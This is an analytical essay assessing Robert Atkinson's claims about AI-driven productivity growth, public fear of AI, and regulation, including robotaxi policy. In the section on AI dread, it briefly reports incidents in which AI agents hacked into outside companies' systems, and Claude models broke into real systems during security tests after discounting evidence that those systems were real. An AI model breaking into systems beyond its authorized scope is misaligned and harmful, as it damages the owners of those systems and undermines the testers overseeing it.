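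Two percent growth is also faster than in the slump of 1973 to 1995, but slower than in 1995 to 2008 or the postwar boom. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, find that US productivity is growing as fast as or faster than in most advanced economies, but slowly by US historical standards. "Disappointing" would be a more defensible description of this growth than "crisis".

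Manufacturing is the exception. Summaries on ITIF's *Productivity* page describe factory productivity growth as stagnant after a sharp slowdown since 2005, while productivity is rising in "nontraded" sectors, which serve local customers. This is awkward for Atkinson, who in 2016 thought such local activities mattered most in a large economy. Weak factory productivity growth may be a serious problem for competition with China, but that is a different problem from slow productivity growth across the economy.

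### How much of the recovery is due to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth is still small. They also judge that the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. AI use is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all.

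They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, and they think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. Their account of the present therefore fits Atkinson's forecast of a delayed payoff better than it fits any suggestion that the recovery already reflects AI's effects.

Bontadini and colleagues disagree with the Fed economists about the present, concluding that AI is already materially affecting US productivity figures. They attribute half of the growth from 2017 to 2024 (1 percentage point a year) and half of the acceleration (0.6 of a point) to software products and software research. The two groups are partly measuring different things. Software includes a great deal besides generative AI, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, when most of the 2017–2024 period was over. If older software caused much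 of the speedup, Bontadini and colleagues can be right that software mattered even if the Fed economists are right about generative AI.

If AI were already raising productivity, growth should have sped up most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson (2026) tested this by comparing sectors' AI adoption by 2025 with the change in their productivity growth. Sectors that had adopted more AI did speed up more, but with so few sectors, the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakened it considerably, because productivity growth there rose much more than its adoption rate would suggest. Even a clear relationship would not have shown that AI caused the speedup, since sectors that were already modernizing might have bought AI as part of that effort.

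### Evidence from firms and countries

Stronger evidence comes from individual companies. In *Fact of the Week*, Atkinson's ITIF colleague Trelysa Long (2026) summarized a working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues, *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, which measures a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. If one company's share rose by one standard deviation more than another's, a typical gap between firms, its sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more from 2018 to 2024 and its total factor productivity by 7.5 points more. Both differences amount to roughly one point a year.

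Causation could run the other way, because a thriving company can afford to hire AI specialists. Babina and colleagues report that the result is not explained by firms already pulling ahead before they invested, or by acquisitions, offshoring or pandemic shocks. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business' *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* adds that the gains built up gradually over several years, as one would expect if AI helps firms only after they reorganize. These checks make simple reverse causation less likely, but they can't rule out that a company hires AI staff because its managers expect a good decade for reasons outsiders don't see.

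The gain of one point a year is not comparable to the equal national gain in Atkinson's testimony, because Babina and colleagues compare publicly traded companies with one another. If a company that invests in AI takes customers from a rival, its sales per worker rise and the rival's fall, but the country may gain little. Their data also end in 2024, so much of the AI they cover predates chatbots.

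The study offers some support for what Atkinson wrote in 2016 about firms that reorganized around information technology. Babina and colleagues find that 58 percent of AI jobs, compared with 31 percent of other jobs, build what they call organization capital, meaning a firm's own systems, know-how and ways of working. Adopting AI therefore seems to take more than buying software.

Long's (2026) comparison of countries is much weaker evidence. In *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy*, she compared the share of businesses using AI with GDP per hour worked in 26 OECD countries. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 between 2020 and 2024, excluding 2022. It reached 0.72 in 2024 when she counted only manufacturers' use of AI. A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in AI use statistically account for about 10 percent of the variation in productivity, and a correlation of 0.66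 means about 44 percent.

Long compares levels of productivity, not growth. Countries reached those levels over many decades, so a few years of AI use cannot have caused much of the gap between them. More plausibly, rich, productive countries have more firms able to adopt AI early. Good management could also raise both productivity and AI use. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) reports survey research finding that companies and countries with better personnel management tended to use more AI. Long's article also contains a counterexample. South Korea has overtaken the United States in the share of working-age people who use AI, at 30.7 percent against 28.3 percent, but it produces far less per hour.

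### One formula, two forecasts

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity differ widely, even among economists who use the same method. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who argues for pro-worker AI, estimated the gain in total factor productivity. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average cost saving on those tasks.

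He took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of these, or 4.6 percent of all tasks in the economy. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labor costs. Labor is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. That is less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year, or about a fifteenth of the one percentage point in Atkinson's calculation.

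Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply the same formula to their own reading of the research in *AI and Growth* (2024). Their estimates run from 0.07 percentage points a year, which is Acemoglu's result, to 1.24. The median is 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. No unusual assumptions are needed to reach the median. With Acemoglu's cost saving unchanged, the formula gives 6.9 percent over ten years if AI can affect 60 percent of tasks instead of 20 and is profitable in 80 percent of those instead of 23.

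The dispute is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will be able to do and how soon it will be cheap enough to use for them. Acemoglu's 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, and it should rise as computing gets cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient each year. But Acemoglu argued that the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and to check, so savings on harder work would be smaller. Allowing for this reduced his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent.

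The formula also omits gains from new inventions, because it counts only the savings on existing tasks. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI partly as a better way of inventing things, and a new drug or material could add far more to output than cheaper paperwork does. Nobody can reliably estimate those gains in advance.

Aghion and Bunel also used historical comparisons, which are closer to how Atkinson reasons. If AI raised growth as much as computers did in the United States around 2000, it would add about 0.8 percentage points a year, and if it matched electricity, about 1.3. Atkinson's figure of one point falls between the two. The Goldman Sachs forecasts that Long cites range from 0.3 to 3 points. Business executives expect less than Atkinson hopes for, at least in the near term. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that they expect AI to raise labor productivity by 1.4 percent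 over three years, or slightly under half a point a year.

### Why capability can run ahead of output

These historical comparisons all assume that AI will behave roughly like earlier technologies, but its speed of improvement is a reason to doubt that. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

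The sixteenfold rise exaggerates the change a little, because a score that starts near zero can multiply quickly. Still, electric motors did not go from nearly useless to competitive in about a year. The rise weakens any forecast that holds the share of tasks AI can do at researchers' 2023 estimates. It is also hard to reconcile with the hype cycle, in which people are disappointed because the technology falls short of early claims. Atkinson put AI at the edge of the cycle's trough nine months before that score.

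National output can nevertheless lag far behind such scores. Suppose that a company has 100 hours of freelance work and first gives every project to an AI agent. Checking the results takes 15 hours, and people redo whatever fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the work takes 112.5 hours, more than it would without the agent. At 41.3 percent, it takes about 74 hours, which saves a quarter of the labor before paying for the AI. AI may therefore improve for a long time without being worth anything to a firm, and then can become worth buying within a few months. Even if a firm was right to give up on an agent in 2025, it may be wrong not to try again.

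The index also covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, not the physical and personal work that makes up much of the economy. Even in office work, speeding up one step often moves the delay to the next step. Long cites one study in which software developers using AI completed about 26 percent more tasks, and another in which AI raised the code contributed to whole projects by only 5.9 percent. The studies measured different things, but a smaller gain for whole projects is unsurprising, because someone still has to review the extra code and fit it together.

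RAND, the research organization, expects that AI may follow the pattern of earlier transformational technologies, which took time to play out fully in the economy. Firms can subscribe to an AI model in minutes, whereas factory owners often had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors. But even with a better model, firms still have to decide whom to trust with what, retrain staff and change how departments work together.

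The evidence also predates the latest AI. The data from Babina and colleagues end in 2024, as do Long's country comparisons, and Syverson's adoption figures end in 2025. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, five months before an AI agent first reached 41.3 percent on the index.

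## His claim that fear and regulation will slow AI adoption

Firms need time to learn to use AI, but Atkinson worries more about politics. He argues that people turn against AI because they fear it will take their jobs or do something worse, and politicians respond with taxes, bans and limits on data centers. Companies then adopt AI more slowly, and the country loses the growth he expects from it. He ended his Ripon essay with the comic-strip character Pogo, who met the enemy and found that "he is us". ITIF summarized the essay as a warning that the real danger is self-inflicted policy mistakes, not an AI bubble.

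### The polling figures

Atkinson told the April 2026 House roundtable that two-thirds of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs and 42 percent think it will have more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expect more benefits than drawbacks. ITIF's summary of his remarks cites no polls for these figures. The first is close to a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years.

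The other two probably come from Ipsos polling cited in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Atkinson's remarks on patents closely match Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which says the United States has higher-impact patents and China has more publications, citations and patents. Ipsos asks people in 30 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

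Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the share of people who agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, which casts doubt on Atkinson's 42 percent. In the previous year's edition, 39 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed. If those shares then rose to 42 and 88, his 42 percent would be the Americans who see more *benefits*, and he or ITIF reversed the answer. Correcting that mistake would help his case, since it would mean that most Americans did not agree. If he reported the figure correctly, he compared Americans who gave one answer with Chinese people who gave the opposite one, and his audience could not tell how many Americans were optimistic.

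The Chinese figure is also somewhat unreliable. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. Some may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. The gap between the countries is probably too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

Atkinson said it was "no wonder" that Americans who expect job losses see more drawbacks in AI. But worry about AI and a negative view of it are less closely linked than he implies. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while anxiety about AI also rose. Many people seem to be both worried about AI and in favor of it.

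National gloom has not kept the United States from leading in AI either. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimated that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States had about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Wang still agrees with Atkinson that Americans must calm their fears if they want to pull further ahead.

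### Panic or evidence

Atkinson explains the fear partly with the "tech panic cycle", a model from the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate. In this model, alarm about a new technology grows until the technology becomes ordinary, then alarmists move on to the next one. An excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) gives the example of Wired, which published "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and a calmer sequel eight years later. Atkinson adds that American culture used to favor technology and business but has turned against both.

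In an October 8, 2026 newsletter post, "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains", Atkinson argued that our brains react to uncertainty with fear before we have time to reason, and that giving in to such panics is bad for humanity. People in general may react this way, but that can't explain why Americans are so much more worried about AI than the Chinese, whose brains work the same way. A change in culture could explain the difference, as could different experiences of AI or government.

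Neither explanation shows that a particular fear is mistaken. The panic cycle describes false alarms and leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. Some other dangers shrank because governments acted. Atkinson cites the car, which "kill[s] people", as a technology whose benefits far exceeded its drawbacks. Governments responded with licensing, seat belts and crash standards, and people went on buying cars.

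The list of messages about AI that he considers false is also very broad, including claims that AI violates privacy, floods the internet with garbage, deskills professions and kills jobs. Even if AI leaves the total number of jobs unchanged, as he expects, people can still be right to fear losing their own.

ITIF's *Debate* (2026) lists Atkinson as a speaker at George Washington University on October 3, against the motion that "the risks of artificial intelligence outweigh its benefits". He had already argued in the Ripon essay that new technologies always bring problems, but that their benefits have vastly outweighed them. That is a fair reply to people who object to AI because it will disrupt offices, but a weak one to people who fear a kind of harm that no earlier technology could cause.

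Some of the concern also follows real events. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) described a September meeting in suburban New Jersey where residents questioned their congresswoman about data centers and self-improving machines. They had been reading about a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Also in September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covered four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

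Barrett agrees with Atkinson that AI executives feed the fear of AI, and treats their apocalyptic talk as misdirection. But people who worry about AI after reading about a real incident are not simply repeating a sales pitch, and not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, recounts that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that month and said that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Daniel Castro, who wrote the piece, is a colleague of Atkinson's, and Atkinson could share the position in its title. The title also implies that AI could be safer than it is.

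### What he opposes and what he wants

Atkinson's first rule for policymakers is to "do no harm", yet he wants a good deal of government action. The table draws on his Ripon essay and his August 2026 commentary.

| Subject | What he opposes | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Changing the tax code to discourage automation; policy meant to keep existing workers from ever losing their jobs | Better training and help for people who change jobs |
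| AI companies | Early taxes and heavy rules on the European model; stricter antitrust scrutiny | Support against foreign governments that single out American firms |
| Data centers | Resistance to building them | Faster environmental review; newer technology in the power grid |
| Data | Restrictive privacy laws; new rules on using workers' expertise to train AI | Common standards, model contracts and a way for people to donate their data |
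| Driverless taxis | Prohibitions on wider deployment | More driverless taxis and lower fares |

On construction, he wants Congress to pass the SPEED Act, which would change how federal agencies review the environmental effects of projects, and to press the federal energy regulator to make utilities consider new transmission technology. He also wants to open up data, including health, education and city records. He doesn't discuss the risk that loosening privacy law to do this could provoke the kind of opposition he is trying to avoid.

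### From opposition to policy

Opposition to AI has reached politics. Atkinson told the roundtable that a backlash against data centers was building even though the leading AI developers had promised that their demand would not raise consumers' electricity prices. According to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, Republicans like data centers more than Democrats do, but even they are more likely to oppose building them than to support it. Another contributor to the same issue of The Ripon Forum attributed most of the anger to a real fear about the future, shared by both parties. That supports Atkinson's view that fear is the cause, though a promise about electricity prices would do little to calm such a fear.

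Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on building data centers, as the LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* notes. Sanders has also introduced a bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund, which the R Street Institute criticized in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026). Both are proposals, and Congress could choose to speed up AI adoption instead. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro describes a possible alliance of progressives and populists that would constrain the pace of AI, and another of pragmatists in both parties that would speed up its use.

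Investors had not been scared off when Atkinson wrote his essay. He cited a McKinsey estimate of $592 billion in US spending on AI in 2025, almost 2 percent of GDP. A local ban on data centers may do little to slow adoption, because a hospital in Ohio can use a model that runs in Texas. A national moratorium, however, would make computing scarcer and more expensive for everyone, and firms that had barely begun to use AI might delay further adoption.

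### Driverless taxis

In August 2026, ITIF published Atkinson's proposal to automate taxi and rideshare driving. He argued that if governments stopped prohibiting companies from deploying driverless cars more broadly, fares could fall and investment rise. Companies would need people to build and maintain the cars, and lower fares would create jobs elsewhere, as lower premiums do in his insurance example. He also thinks taxi and rideshare work is hard on drivers, and cited a study from Cameroon in which 73 percent of taxi drivers had had low back pain in the previous year.

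Law does hold back a working product in the case of robotaxis. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week in other American cities. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to permit commercial service, and on March 31 New York let Waymo's eight-car pilot expire. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, defends the city's caution. Elsewhere, fear of losing jobs has led unions to ask for outright bans, much as Atkinson describes. Lee (2025), in *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, warned that robotaxis could become ubiquitous in Republican states and illegal in Democratic ones.

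Delay could lead to more deaths as well as cost money. Fortune reported in November 2026 on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) cites such findings alongside the more than 278,000 people who died in US traffic from 2018 to 2024, or about 40,000 a year, and faults Congress for failing to pass two bills that would have spread the technology. If driverless cars replaced 1 percent of American driving and cut deaths on those miles by the same 82 percent, each year of delay would mean about 325 more deaths.

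That estimate is uncertain because Waymo's 82 percent refers to crashes with injuries. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The Examiner's piece also exaggerates what Congress could have done, because Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

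California acted for a different reason than New York. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets.

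A good average safety record doesn't show whether a car will stay out of a closed road where people are working. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier, so most of its 270 million miles came from other roads. Because the cars share software, one car's mistake can recur across the fleet, as it did at the closure. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops. California restricted the cars in response to a specific failure, and only where they had failed. Atkinson's complaint about prohibitions, made three months earlier, applies much better to New York.

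Meanwhile, the federal government was moving toward Atkinson's position. In a July letter that Holland & Knight (2026) describe, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to lift caps on deployment and create a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws. Uber is trying persuasion, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). The company acknowledged worries about jobs, congestion and safety, and said it could not get driverless cars into Chicago, Boston or New York without addressing them.

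### How much regulation slows adoption

Driverless taxis are an unusual case because they need permission to operate, whereas an accounting firm can subscribe to an AI model without asking anyone. In the Ripon essay and his 2026 remarks on the subject, Atkinson does not estimate how much regulation slows the use of AI in ordinary businesses.

Some evidence supports his claim. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with more than a thousand American managers. Those shown proposed AI rules gave more weight to safety and privacy but were less inclined to adopt AI. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number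 of new ones being added.

The experiment measured intentions, and the app study concerned an older technology and a law about personal data. Neither measured AI adoption or growth. There is little evidence from AI laws themselves, since the EU's AI Act began to apply only in 2025, and in stages.

Firms also hold back from AI for reasons other than fear and regulation. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) uses a Census Bureau survey in which American firms with no plans to use AI gave as their main reason that it did not apply to their business. Other firms need to reorganize first. Atkinson accepts that new technologies usually disappoint before they produce benefits, so he can't treat slow adoption as a sign of bad policy unless he separates the effects of policy from this usual delay.

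Rules might even speed adoption if they made people trust AI more. AI News (2026) reports that only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The share is 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, where people are also among the most optimistic about AI. But people who trust their government may be more trusting in general. Europe also fits this argument poorly, because more people trust the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China, yet Europeans are more nervous about AI than people in Asia. Atkinson's colleagues Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro made a similar objection in 2018, arguing that stricter privacy laws had not led Europeans to trust or use the internet more.

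How much regulation reduces growth also depends on whether it delays a use of AI or prevents it. Atkinson's extra percentage point of annual growth would make GDP 22 percent larger after twenty years. If rules delayed the start by three years, the gain would be 18 percent, leaving GDP about 3 percent lower than it would have been without the delay. If rules permanently cut the extra growth by a third, the gain would be 14 percent and the loss more than twice as large. California can lift its freeway bar once Waymo fixes the cars, but a city that never admits driverless taxis permanently loses their benefit.
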